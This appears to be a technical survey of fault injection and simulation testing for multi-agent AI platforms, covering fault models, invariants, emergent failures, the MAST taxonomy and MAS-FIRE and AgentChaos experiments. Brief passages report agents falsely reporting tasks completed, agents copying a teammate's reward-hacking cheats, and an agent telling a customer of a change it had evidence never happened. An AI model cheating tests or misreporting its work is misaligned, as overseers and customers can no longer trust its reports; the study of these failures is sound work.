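# Fault injection and simulation testing for multi-agent AI platforms before launch

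## Multi-agent platforms, faults and tests

A multi-agent AI platform is software that lets several agents run side by side, exchange messages, call tools and share records. An agent here is a language model that runs in a loop, reading messages, calling tools and acting towards a goal.

Like multi-agent platforms, databases and cloud services consist of many parts that exchange messages and sometimes fail. Over decades, their engineers have developed ways to expose failures before customers encounter them. One is fault injection, which means deliberately causing a chosen fault, such as a lost message or a tool that stops responding, and recording what the system does. Other methods run the whole system in a simulator or check a mathematical description of it. Researchers have begun to apply these methods to agents, but it is still unclear how well they transfer to language models.

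### The parts of a platform

Besides the agents, a platform usually contains an orchestrator, message channels, tools and shared records. The orchestrator, often an agent itself, assigns tasks and combines the results. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) calls a team with an orchestrator centralized. A centralized team needs fewer channels and can restrict updates to a shared record to one agent at a time, but one slow agent can delay all the others. In a decentralized team the agents choose their own tasks, which raises the risk that two of them change the same record at once.

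Tools are functions that an agent can call to act outside the model, for example to query a database, send an email or pay out money. Shared records are any data that more than one agent can read or change, such as a table of orders or a directory of code.

Two open standards cover much of the traffic. Under one of them, the Model Context Protocol (MCP, 2026), an AI application requests a list of a server's tools, sends the model's tool calls to that server and returns the results to the model. The Model Context Protocol maintainers explain that every request has been self-contained since the release of 28 July 2026, so a server that needs to track state across calls has to give the model an explicit handle to pass back.

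Google published Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for messages between agents, in April 2025. It lets one agent delegate a task to another and follow it until it reaches a final state such as "completed" or "failed". The delegating agent sees a public description of the other agent and the state of the task, but Ghumare (2026) stresses in *A2A v1.0* that it does not see the other agent's tools, memory or plans.

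Mieczkowski and colleagues list four properties that agent teams share with distributed systems (groups of computers that cooperate over a network). Each agent works from its own local context without a view of the whole, agents coordinate through messages, they work at the same time, and any of them may stall or produce something wrong. But computers on a network use fixed message formats, whereas agents write natural language, which a receiver can misread. An agent's mistake may also lie entirely in the meaning of a well-formed message.

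In *Multi-Agent Systems Have a Distributed Systems Problem*, Meiklejohn (2026) describes a real case in which two instances of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, were working on the same project. Each created a database migration (a file that changes the structure of a database) and numbered it 267. The contents differed, and the later file silently overwrote the earlier one. Database engineers call this a lost update and have had remedies for it since the 1970s. Meiklejohn, who spent a decade working on such remedies, found no equivalent in the well-known multi-agent frameworks, though he is unsure how cleanly the remedies would transfer. His evidence is one developer's experience, but a lost update can happen whenever two agents write to the same place without coordinating.

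### A refund platform

An invented example, a shop that handles refunds with four agents, helps define the remaining terms. An intake agent reads customers' messages and opens refund requests. Two payment agents, A and B, pick up open requests and pay them. An auditor checks the result. All four share an order record, and the payment agents call a refund tool that pays out every time it accepts a call. The shop's one strict rule is that no order receives more than one refund.

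A clean run for order 1001 looks like this:

1. The intake agent reads the customer's message and marks the order "refund requested".
2. Payment agent A reads the record and finds no refund.
3. A calls the refund tool, which pays and returns a confirmation.
4. A writes "refunded" in the record.
5. The auditor reads the record, finds one refund and reports the case closed.

### Faults, errors and failures

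Engineers distinguish between "fault", "error" and "failure", which are near-synonyms in everyday speech. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as the event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the established or supposed cause of an error.

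Suppose the refund tool pays the refund for order 1001, but the network drops the confirmation and A stops without updating the record. The lost confirmation is the fault. The error is the incorrect record, which still reads "refund requested" although the money has been sent. If B then picks up the request and pays again, the customer receives two refunds, which is the failure. If the auditor first checks the record against the bank statement and corrects the record, the error doesn't cause a failure. Avižienis and colleagues point out that many errors don't lead to failures. This is one reason a system can look healthy while containing many faults.

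Faults can also be dormant. For example, the line "if a call gets no answer, call again" in A's instructions has no effect until a call goes unanswered. Avižienis and colleagues use "vulnerability" for an internal fault like this, which allows an outside fault to do harm. They also count it as a failure when a system follows its specification exactly but the specification described the job badly. This matters for agents because their specification is often a few paragraphs of prose.

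A fault model lists the faults that a test will cause, and where, how often and for how long it will cause them. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) gives an example for agents that call tools. It contains twelve fault modes, each attached to a particular call, such as the second attempt to create a charge. Four of the twelve look identical to the agent, which sees only a timeout. The service may never have executed the request, may have executed it and lost the reply, may execute it 90 seconds later, or may execute it after a delay of anywhere from 40 seconds to two hours. Another mode delivers a single request twice. This is not unusual, and Ghumare advises anyone who receives A2A notifications to assume duplicate deliveries. A test result applies only to the faults on the list, so the list should be reported with the result.

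### Invariants, oracles and two kinds of property

An invariant is a condition that must hold in every state of the system. For the refund platform, let R(o, s) be the number of refunds that the payment provider has executed for order o by the time the system is in state s. The invariant is then

R(o, s) ≤ 1 for every order o and every reachable state s.

The count comes from the payment provider and not from the order record, because the record may itself be in error.

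That is a choice of oracle, meaning whatever decides whether a test run was correct. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, observe that the same request can lead to different and equally acceptable answers, so a tester cannot just compare an agent's output with one expected text. An invariant on the number of refunds avoids part of this difficulty because the count doesn't depend on how the answer is worded, though it can't show whether the customer deserved the refund. Li's oracle also works by counting. A program reads a ledger of every effect the simulated services carried out, and no language model acts as judge. The agents' own reports would have been a poor oracle, because in 90% of the runs that produced a duplicate effect, the agent reported the task as completed.

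The refund invariant belongs to the class of safety properties, which require that nothing bad ever happens. Liveness properties require that something good eventually happens, for instance that every approved request eventually leads to a payment. (In the dependability literature "safety" has another meaning, the absence of catastrophic consequences.) Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave the distinction its formal shape:

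- If a run violates a safety property, there is an identifiable point at which the bad thing happened, and no continuation of the run can repair it.
- For a liveness property, every unfinished run still has some continuation that satisfies it.

They also proved that every property of a run, in their formal sense, is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property.

A test can catch a broken safety property, because the second refund appears in the ledger. Strictly speaking, it can't catch a broken liveness property, because every test ends and a payment that hasn't arrived by then might still arrive later. Testers get round this by setting a deadline. "Every approved request leads to a payment within ten minutes" is a safety property, which is broken once ten minutes pass without a payment. Testers need requirements that the platform makes the payments it should, as well as requirements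 that rule out wrong ones, because a platform that never pays anyone satisfies the refund invariant.

### What a clean demonstration leaves out

The five-step run satisfies the invariant. It would look exactly the same on a platform that breaks the invariant regularly.

The order in which agents take their steps can cause failures. Suppose A and B both pick up order 1001, and each reads the record, calls the refund tool if the record shows no refund, and then writes "refunded". Two sequences of three steps can interleave in 6!/(3! × 3!) = 20 ways. In two of these, one agent finishes before the other begins, so the second reads "refunded" and stops. In the other eighteen, each agent reads the record before the other has written to it, and the shop pays twice. Both agents follow their instructions, so a test of either one alone would pass. A failure like this, which arises only from the interaction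 between agents, is an emergent failure. If the auditor's two steps (read the record, report) can fall anywhere among the six, the number of orderings rises to 560, and in many of them the auditor reads the record too early to detect the double refund. The orderings are not equally likely, and a demonstration with one request in the queue may show the harmless order every time.

The demonstration also had a refund tool that answered promptly. If the call times out instead, A has to decide whether to try again. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) describes three possibilities: the original call may have failed, may still be running, or may have finished without the result being visible yet. A retry completes the job if the call failed, but creates a duplicate in the other two cases. If A gives up, a customer whose refund failed gets nothing. A can retry safely with an idempotency key, a label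 that lets the service recognise a repeated request and ignore it, provided the tool accepts one and A reuses the original key.

Li measured how often agents get this wrong, in 25,930 runs with nine recent models on six simulated services. When a service had carried out the action but the reply was lost, frontier models instructed to act exactly once duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs, because they checked before retrying. When the original request was still in flight, the same check found nothing, and they duplicated the action in 56% of runs. When the network delivered a request twice, they duplicated the action in 74%. Repeated refunds are harmless in Li's sandbox, so the duplicates there are charges, emails, posts and similar actions, but the shop's refund tool has no such protection. A demonstration in which every tool answers would not reveal these failure rates.

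Older systems follow the same pattern. In *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS*, Brooker and Desai cite a 2014 study by Yuan and colleagues, who found that incorrect handling of nonfatal errors triggered 92% of the catastrophic failures in the distributed systems they examined. Brooker and Desai argue that the fault-free case is simpler, runs constantly and gets more testing, so its bugs are found early.

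Agents may also behave differently when the order of steps and the tool responses are the same, because a language model's output varies from one call to the next. Huo and colleagues note that a test may pass once and fail the next time with no change to the system. If the refund platform paid twice in 5% of otherwise identical and independent runs, there would still be about a 36% chance that twenty demonstrations would show no double payment (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). Developers also seem to do little testing for such faults. According to figures that Huo and colleagues cite, only 7–8% of the tests in open-source agent projects concern security, performance, resilience and similar requirements, and most of those concern security.

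### Why test before launch

If a shop skips these tests and only monitors the live platform, it will learn of a second refund after the money has left. The checks themselves may be the same in both cases. Brooker and Desai describe a tool at Amazon's cloud division that compares a system's logs with its formal specification, both during tests and in production. *Always-On Agents*, a 2026 survey of agents with lasting memory, says that payments, messages and deleted files "often have no literal undo", since the agent does not own the systems it has changed. Of the 435 works the survey classified, 27 offered any rollback mechanism. The shop can ask for its money back, or send a second email to apologise for the first, but these are new actions that can also go wrong. Li accordingly counts a duplicate charge as a duplicate even if the agent later refunds it.

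Some designs narrow the gap by delaying actions. *Cordon* (Chen, 2026) proposes a runtime that stages irreversible effects and releases them only after checking the whole task. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) separates effects the platform can delay, effects it can reverse, and effects it can neither delay nor reverse. The platform must still send the money eventually, and the software that checks each release should be tested too. Tests use no real money, so the tester can let the double refund happen a thousand times and vary the fault each time. But tests lack the live platform's real mix of customers and breakdowns.

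The methods differ mainly in what they disturb and in how much of the real system they keep:

- Fault injection at the level of agents alters a role's instructions, a message or a model's response, and traces what follows.
- Partition tests, which the Jepsen project made standard for databases, split the agents into groups that keep running but cannot reach each other, and then check the timed record of every operation.
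- Concurrency tests have several agents change the same record at once and look for lost or contradictory updates.
- TLA+ is a language for writing down a system's rules mathematically, so that a program called a model checker can search every reachable state for a violation.
- Chaos experiments break tools or interrupt actions in a running system and measure whether normal service continues.
- Deterministic simulation runs the system under a scheduler that controls timing, message order and randomness, so that a tester can repeat any run exactly.
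- Sandboxes give agents imitation tools and records to act on, sometimes with a whole population of simulated users.

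## What makes a failure emergent

Testing agents one at a time takes little effort and catches many failures, so fault injection, simulation and the other methods are worth the extra effort mainly for the failures it misses. *Emergent (mis)behavior vs. complex software systems* (Mogul, 2006) uses "emergent" for behaviour that is hard to predict from the behaviour of a system's components. Rushby, in *On Emergent Misbehavior And How MILS Could Help* (2013), suspects that the word is "more glitter than substance". In his view, a failure counts as emergent only until engineers have a theory that explains it. He has a point, so a usable definition should specify which tests failed to predict the failure.

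### A definition

A failure of a multi-agent platform is emergent if it meets two conditions:

1. It comes from the way agents affect one another through messages, shared records or tools.
2. Tests of each agent alone, written from that agent's own job description, would not have predicted it, or would have predicted it far less often than it happens.

The second condition refers to the job description because, with hindsight, a tester can turn almost any emergent failure into a test of one agent. After the double refund, for instance, the tester can run payment agent A alone and have a script write "refunded" in the record just after A reads it. A pays anyway and fails the test. But A's instructions don't mention a second payment agent, so a tester working from them would have had little reason to write that script.

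An emergent failure still has a cause. The double refund comes from a fault in the platform's design, which lets two agents work on one order without a lock. Rushby describes the general pattern by writing X‖Y for components X and Y running together. Engineers may verify that X‖Y meets requirement P and that X‖Z meets requirement Q, and still find that X‖Y‖Z violates P, because Z affects the other two in a way nobody considered. When every tool responds, the shop's intake agent paired with either A or B never refunds an order twice, but all three together sometimes do. Rushby gives this pattern as the reason the US aviation regulator certifies only complete aircraft and engines.

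A component failure doesn't meet the second condition, even when many agents share it. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical fraud-detection system whose five agents derive from the same base model and all miss the same new kind of fraud. Their agreement creates false confidence. But this is still a component failure, because testing any one of the agents on that kind of fraud would reveal the problem.

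In an attack, someone chooses a message, document or tool result with the intent to do harm. The definition of an emergent failure doesn't depend on intent, so a failure that an attacker sets off may or may not be emergent.

### Three hard cases

Two agents that overwrite each other's work, like the coding agents that both created migration 267, easily fit the definition because each produced a valid file. Khan (2026) constructs a subtler example in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*. A flight-booking agent reads "14 June" in a shared record and spends several seconds drafting the reservation. Meanwhile, the user changes the date to 21 June through another agent. The flight agent then books the 14th. No part of the software has malfunctioned, yet the booking contradicts the record.

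A failure in which later agents accept a wrong figure is harder to classify. In another invented example from Reid and colleagues, a forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as "105K", and three later agents order the materials, rearrange the factory and book the trucks. The misreading is a component failure. If the later agents act on any forecast they receive, testing each one alone would reveal that too, and the outcome is a plain cascade.

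Now suppose a later agent checks the figure. The forecaster misreads one chart in 100, and the checker, tested alone, catches nine out of ten misreadings. These results predict a wrong order in 1 in 1,000 cases. If the platform produces 6 in 1,000, because the checker tends to accept a figure that two other agents have already used, the extra five are emergent.

Agents seem to correct each other less than one would hope. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, analysed 3,211 failed debates between agents running on open-weight models. Errors in reaching consensus increased in the second round, when the agents first saw each other's answers. Reasoning errors appeared in 35% of both the failed debates and a sample of 500 successful ones, whereas failures to recover from an error appeared in 94% of the failed debates and 37% of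 the successful ones. Part of that gap is true by definition, since a debate that ends with the wrong answer has not recovered. The effect of group size is better evidence of weak correction, because going from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures, and the larger groups suppressed correct minority answers more often.

One way to trace a cascade is to find the earliest decisive step, the first step whose correction would have turned the failed run into a success. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) uses a language model to estimate this step from the log. This should trace the misread chart failure to the misreading. It traces the double refund to one of the two payments, although the agent that made it did nothing wrong given what it had read. Because the method identifies one agent and one step for each failed run, it suits cascades better than failures where no single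 agent is to blame. People find the task difficult too. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three annotators all chose the same point of failure in only 74% of cases.

Copied cheating is the hardest case to classify as emergent, because every agent that cheats breaks an explicit rule. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found that agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Ordinary tests of single agents would have shown far less cheating, so the failure qualifies as emergent. But agents also cheated without a teammate. When their instructions stated that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had neither that sentence nor earlier work to copy. A tester who knew this could have found much of the problem by testing one agent, which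 supports Rushby's view that emergence depends on what people already understand.

### Four kinds of emergent failure

Emergent failures fall into four kinds, according to what goes wrong between the agents:

- Failures of ordering occur only in some interleavings of the agents' steps. The double refund, the overwritten migration and the booking for the wrong day belong here.
- Failures that spread from a fault start with something identifiable, such as a lost message or a wrong figure, and grow because of how the parts react to each other. LibreTexts' *War Stories* gives an example from computer networks. Someone unplugs a cable, a message addressed to everyone bounces off the open end, and the central node sends it to everyone again, over and over.
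- Loss or change of meaning occurs when a message arrives but the receiver takes it to mean something else, or when details disappear as agents pass it on. Reid and colleagues imagine a power-grid agent that reports a substation as "stable", meaning out of immediate danger. A communications agent announces that power is back, and the surge in demand causes a second blackout.
- Learned or copied group behaviour occurs when agents change how they work after seeing what others do, as with the cheating. A way of acting spreads, and not just one error, so correcting the first instance may not stop it.

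Some failures are of more than one kind. A checker that trusts a figure because two other agents have used it copies their judgement and also helps a fault spread.

Other group failures belong to none of the four. In *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*, Meiklejohn (2026) reviews Silo-Bench, a benchmark that spreads the information needed for a problem across several agents. In 1,620 experiments, the agents exchanged the right information but often failed to combine it into a correct answer. If a single agent with all the information would also fail, the fault lies in the agent's reasoning, so better communication won't help.

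### What the MAST taxonomy counted

The best-known classification of observed failures is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), by Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*. It draws on 1,642 traces (logs of complete runs) from seven frameworks. Six human experts helped develop the categories, and a language model applied them to the full collection. There are 14 failure modes in three groups, with these shares of all the failures labelled:

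| Group | Failure modes |
|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Repeating steps 15.7%; not knowing when to stop 12.4%; disobeying the task specification 11.8%; losing conversation history 2.8%; disobeying the role specification 1.5% |
| Misalignment between agents (32.3%) | Mismatch between reasoning and action 13.2%; drifting off the task 7.4%; not asking for clarification 6.8%; restarting the conversation 2.2%; ignoring another agent's input 1.9%; withholding information 0.85% |
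| Task verification (23.5%) | Incorrect verification 9.1%; missing or incomplete verification 8.2%; stopping too early 6.2% |

Most of these failures are probably not emergent. An agent can repeat steps or disobey its task without any teammates. Even in the middle group, the most common failure is a mismatch between an agent's reasoning and its action, which testing that agent alone could reveal. The group's other failures account for about 19% of the labels.

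The frameworks in MAST failed on 41–87% of tasks, but these rates are out of date because the frameworks ran on models from 2023 to 2025, such as GPT-4o. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST's categories to agents on newer models and found that some failure modes were poor indicators of whether a run succeeded. With Gemini 3 Flash, more than half of both successful and failed runs contained repeated steps. Incorrect verification was more informative, appearing in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones.

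The labels are also less certain than they first appeared. Cemri and colleagues reported agreement between annotators of 0.88, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. *Repair or Resample?* reported 0.62 on its own set of runs, using four categories derived from MAST. *MASIF* (2026) reused the collection and kept 1,048 traces after dropping those that had no verifiable outcome or could not be reproduced.

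MAST has no category for ordering failures, which is its most important gap for fault testing. Khan explains that current benchmarks rarely make agents compete for shared records, so the traces hardly ever contain such failures. Their absence from MAST is therefore weak evidence that they are rare on real platforms.

### How far the comparison with distributed systems goes

Ordering failures are familiar from distributed systems, which is one reason to borrow that field's testing methods. Mieczkowski and colleagues argue that existing distributed systems theory should predict how agent teams behave, because the two share independence, concurrency, communication and fallibility.

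They tested this on coding jobs with teams of one to five agents. One prediction came from Amdahl's law, which limits the speedup from s workers to

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s),

where p is the share of the work that can run in parallel. If half of it can, no number of workers will more than double the speed. As predicted, teams gained most on highly parallel jobs and almost nothing on serial ones. Teams whose agents chose their own tasks also had a median of 19 failed software tests, against 4 for teams with assigned tasks, which Mieczkowski and colleagues attribute to conflicts such as overwritten files.

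These results support the comparison for speed and coordination. But Mieczkowski and colleagues didn't inject faults into these teams, and they leave fault tolerance to future work. Their experiments therefore can't show whether agents react to a lost message or a crashed teammate the way machines do.

The comparison with distributed systems is weakest where agents have to interpret one another's messages. Distributed systems theory does have a term, "Byzantine fault", for when a machine gives wrong answers while appearing to work, and Meiklejohn argues that language-model agents produce such faults constantly. Classical protocols let the working machines outvote the faulty ones, provided that fewer than a third of all the machines are faulty. Agents built on the same model may all make the same mistake, in which case they would vote for the wrong answer.

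Failures are harder to identify in agents because their output varies from run to run. One failing run can be enough to find a bug in a conventional program, but with agents the tester has to estimate how often the failure occurs. Failing runs can also be hard to spot. *MAESTRO* (2026) describes runs that end in plausible but unusable answers without any error signal.

Agents may also improvise a repair. When agents could choose their own tasks, they picked up work that slower teammates had not finished. The median gap between the slowest agent and the average was 1.42 seconds in these teams, compared with 2.64 seconds in teams with fixed assignments. Improvisation can do damage too. Meiklejohn saw a coding agent "fix" a bug by undoing another agent's deliberate change. A platform may therefore survive a fault in one run because of a repair that the agents won't make in the next.

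### Which methods could reach which failures

No single method finds every fault, even in conventional software. Newcombe, Rath and colleagues (2014), in *Use of Formal Methods at Amazon Web Services*, used TLA+ to find departures from a system's intended logic. They did not expect it to find lasting slowdowns, in which a brief pause makes clients time out and retry, which overloads the server further. *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods*, the 2015 version of the paper, reports that subtle concurrency bugs survived both fault-injection and stress testing.

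The table below is a hypothesis about agents, based on how each method works and not on test results.

| Method | Kinds it could reach | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fault injection at the level of agents | Spread from a fault; change of meaning | Rare orderings |
| Partition tests | Ordering; spread from a fault | Messages that arrive but mislead |
| Concurrency tests | Ordering | Failures that involve no shared record |
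| TLA+ | Ordering; spread from a fault, if the specification includes the fault | Anything that depends on what a message means |
| Chaos experiments | Spread from a fault | Rare orderings; gradual changes in behaviour |
| Deterministic simulation | Ordering; spread from a fault | New model responses, if the simulator only replays recorded ones |
| Sandboxes | Change of meaning; group behaviour | Rare orderings; quirks of the real tools |

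If the hypothesis is right, methods that systematically search or repeat runs will mostly find ordering failures and spreading faults, while misunderstandings and copied behaviour will appear only when testers run real models many times. A TLA+ specification that exposed a misunderstanding between agents, or a sandbox that reliably found rare interleavings, would be evidence against the hypothesis.

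## Injecting faults into roles, messages and model responses

Agent-level fault injection changes the text agents work from, so it should be best at exposing failures that spread from an initial fault and messages that lose their meaning as agents pass them on.

### How an injector works

An injector is a program placed at a boundary, a point where text passes between parts of the platform. The boundary may be between two agents, an agent and a tool, or an agent and its model. The parts on either side send and receive text as usual, so they need no changes.

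Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, built an injector for tool calls with four stages: observe, decide, act and record. The same stages work for messages. Suppose a tester wants to know what the refund platform does when payment agent A receives the wrong amount:

1. Observe: the intake agent sends A the message "Order 1001, refund €40", and the injector reads it before A does.
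2. Decide: a rule in the test's configuration says to alter messages from the intake agent to A with probability 0.3. The injector draws a number from a pseudo-random generator, which produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same seed.
3. Act: if the number is below 0.3, the injector changes €40 to €400 and passes the message on. Under other rules it might delay the message or withhold it.
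4. Record: the injector writes the original text, the altered text and the rule to a log that the agents can't see.

The tester then compares the run with a clean run of the same request.

Iannillo and colleagues point out that, even with the same seed, their injector repeats its decisions only if the agent also repeats its earlier calls. If A asks the intake agent one extra question in the second run, every later random draw shifts by one and the fault hits a different message. The models' output also varies between runs.

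The clean run should pass through the same injector with the changes switched off. Otherwise, a bug or slowdown in the injector would look like an effect of the fault. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set up their clean runs this way in *When Messages Go Wrong*, a study of lost and damaged messages. Iannillo and colleagues also ran every task without an injector and found no significant difference from runs with an idle injector.

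Testers should also check that the fault happened, because a run may end before it reaches the chosen boundary. Zhou and colleagues exclude such runs when they analyze the fault's effects. In Iannillo and colleagues' experiment, no fault fired in 55 of the 450 runs meant to have one. The average task score fell by 60% with those runs included and by 67% without them. A tester who drops such runs should also drop the matching clean runs, because tasks that never reach the boundary may be unusually easy or hard.

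### Faults of form and faults of meaning

A format fault breaks the structure of a message. A typical example is a missing bracket in JSON, the text format that many tools expect. Testers can inject such a fault with a few lines of code, and the receiving program usually rejects the message at once.

A fault of meaning leaves the message well formed but makes its content wrong, as when €40 becomes €400. Swapping a number is easy, but inserting a plausible false statement into a paragraph of reasoning usually takes a second language model. In *MAS-FIRE*, Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5-mini a template for each kind of fault and had it corrupt the content while keeping the text coherent, for example by replacing a verified fact or turning "likely" into a certainty.

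The false statements that the second model writes may vary widely, from some so glaring that any agent would notice them to others so minor that they make no difference to the task. Jia and colleagues report that 99% of their injections succeeded, but the failed injections they describe are outputs with a faulty structure, so the figure is little evidence of how plausible the false statements were. A tester should at least keep the altered texts and read a sample.

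Some faults are hard to classify. If the network cuts a response short, the fault is one of form, but the response can look complete if it stops at the end of a sentence.

### The MAS-FIRE experiments

MAS-FIRE has 15 types of fault and three ways of injecting them:

| Mechanism | Fault types |
|---|---|
| Changing a prompt | Role ambiguity; blind trust; conflicting instructions; vague instructions |
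| Intercepting and rewriting a response | Inexecutable plan; loss of critical information; hallucination; wrong tool; wrong parameter value; wrong parameter format; memory loss; context length violation |
| Changing where messages go | Message cycle (back to the sender); message storm (many copies); broadcast to unrelated agents |

Jia and colleagues applied these faults to three systems, each running once on GPT-5 and once on DeepSeek-V3. MetaGPT writes code by passing work along a fixed sequence of roles, and keeps all messages in a pool that every agent can read. Table-Critic answers questions about tables. A judge agent checks each answer and sends bad ones back for criticism and revision. Camel pairs a "user" agent with an "assistant" agent, which in this test shopped in a simulated online store. Without faults, they succeeded at these rates:

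| System | Tasks | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | 164 programming problems | 99.0% | 89.0% |
| Table-Critic | 400 table questions | 87.0% | 78.3% |
| Camel | 251 shopping tasks | 37.8% | 33.0% |

The main measure is the robustness score. For a fault f it is

RS(f) = N(f) / T,

where T is the number of tasks that the system completes without any fault, and N(f) is the number of those that it still completes under f. Suppose the refund platform completes 40 of 50 test requests in clean runs, and 30 of those 40 when the injector alters the amounts. Its score is 30/40 = 0.75. The ten requests that it never completed don't count.

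One weakness of the score is that it counts every lost task as an effect of the fault. If each request had an independent 80% chance of success, only about 32 of the 40 would succeed again in a second clean run, giving a score of 0.8 with no fault at all. Jia and colleagues ran each task once per condition, so some of the losses they report are probably ordinary variation, especially for Camel, which had a low success rate without faults. Scoring a second clean run the same way would show how much of the loss is ordinary variation.

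Most of the effects are too large for this to explain. The ranges below cover the two models:

| Fault | MetaGPT | Table-Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Inexecutable plan | 44–56% | over 89% |
| Role ambiguity | 24–32% | 79–91% |
| Conflicting or vague instructions | at most 14% | 17–41% |
| Blind trust | 0% | 6–71% |

In MetaGPT, a bad plan goes straight to the next role, and later roles build on it. In Table-Critic, a judge can send a bad plan back. Jia and colleagues conclude that closed loops of this kind neutralise over 40% of the faults that make linear workflows collapse. But MetaGPT wrote code while Table-Critic answered questions about tables, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the loop from the effect of the task. Removing the judge from Table-Critic and rerunning the same questions would be a more convincing test.

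MetaGPT did well where ordinary code or stored data could compensate for the fault. It scored above 93% under all three message-routing faults because its software filters out duplicates and cycles before an agent sees them. When the injector deleted important information, MetaGPT's agents could often recover it from the shared pool, and they scored above 90%. Camel, which has no such pool, scored about 67%.

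These defences missed most faults of meaning. When the injector planted a hallucination in MetaGPT, its structural safeguards reacted in only 5.5% of runs with DeepSeek-V3 and 42.2% of runs with GPT-5. Recovery then depended on whether an agent checked the false statement against the original task. GPT-5 was better at this, scoring 45% to DeepSeek-V3's 23%. Both models are more than a year old, so these percentages may not hold for current ones.

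### Recovery or disobedience

GPT-5 did much worse than DeepSeek-V3, the weaker model, when Jia and colleagues injected blind trust into Table-Critic. They changed the judge's system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) to tell the judge to trust the answering agent unconditionally, and at the same time put errors into the answering agent's reasoning. Table-Critic scored 6.32% with GPT-5 and 70.61% with DeepSeek-V3. Given the clean success rates, these scores correspond to about 22 of 348 tasks for GPT-5 and 221 of 313 for DeepSeek-V3.

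Jia and colleagues attribute the reversal to how closely each model follows instructions. With GPT-5 as the judge, the system accepted the wrong reasoning and the revision loop never started. DeepSeek-V3 often ignored the instruction and challenged the answer, which accidentally rescued the task. The explanation is plausible, but one number offered for it is weak evidence. Jia and colleagues report that the GPT-5 judge let the error through in about 93.68% of the failed cases. That is exactly 100 minus 6.32, so it is probably the overall failure rate and not a separate count of the judge's decisions.

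Arguably, this tests obedience more than recovery. Developers put instructions in the system prompt because they want the model to follow them, and some training aims to make it do so. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) cites *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), in which Wallace and colleagues trained models to prioritize privileged instructions. A judge that ignores "trust the answering agent" might also ignore "never approve a refund above €200", so DeepSeek-V3's higher score is poor evidence that it is the safer model.

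The objection is weaker when the goal is to test the platform. A real developer might write such a line, perhaps to stop two agents from arguing endlessly. The experiment shows that Table-Critic's main protection depends on a few sentences in one prompt. A check in ordinary code would remove that weakness, because no prompt can switch it off.

A better design would separate the two changes by running the system with neither, with only the errors, with only the trust instruction, and with both. The runs with only the errors measure recovery. Comparing them with the runs that have both changes shows how much the instruction suppresses recovery.

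This failure probably isn't emergent by the definition used earlier, because a tester would likely see it after giving the judge the trust instruction and a wrong answer with no other agents running.

Even with an intact prompt, an agent can recover only if it has some evidence that something is wrong. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) examined this in 1,191 runs with injected faults, using single agents that handled retail and airline requests. In one fault, a tool reports that it has changed a reservation when it hasn't. One agent tells the customer that the flight has been changed and only afterwards reads the reservation. Another tells the customer the same thing after reading the unchanged reservation, so only this agent ignored evidence it had already seen.

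He and colleagues found 44 runs in which the agent relied on the false fact and contrary evidence appeared. The evidence appeared before the agent first used the fact in 17 of these runs, and afterwards in the other 27. The 27 late cases are still a problem because the agent could have checked earlier, but the remedy is a compulsory check rather than a better reaction to contradictions. Both kinds of run would count as the same failure in a robustness score.

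### AgentChaos and the ranking of architectures

AgentChaos injects faults at a lower level, in the HTTP client that agents usually use to reach their models. It alters the client while the platform is running, so testers can change a model's response before the agent receives it, without editing the agents' code. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) present the tool in a paper for the ASE software engineering conference.

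The AgentChaos package page lists six basic types of fault: server error, timeout, empty response, truncated response, garbled characters and wrong format. Each can affect either the model's text or its tool calls, and can occur once, at every call, at each call with probability 0.3, or at the first three calls, giving 6 × 2 × 4 = 48 faults. Eight compound scenarios, such as a delay followed by an error, and nine faults at particular positions in the run bring the total to 65. Nearly all are faults of form, so AgentChaos largely complements MAS-FIRE.

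The experiments measured how much faults lowered pass@1, the share of tasks that a system solves at the first attempt, across five agent systems and four models. Truncated responses did the most damage because agents often treated them as complete. Server errors and timeouts did less because the systems detected them and tried again.

According to the web page, the ranking of the systems by robustness is identical for all four models, and this shows that architecture determines robustness. The page's own figures for HumanEval, a set of programming problems, contradict the claim. They give the average drop in percentage points:

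| Model | MapCoder (pipeline) | MAD (debate) | AutoGen (conversation) | EvoMAC (evolutionary) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.61 | 24.20 | 19.44 | 18.48 |
| GPT-5.2 | 49.32 | 18.26 | 21.42 | 23.53 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 46.48 | 17.73 | 15.38 | 19.87 |
| Seed-1.8 | 46.76 | 19.11 | 20.00 | 20.55 |

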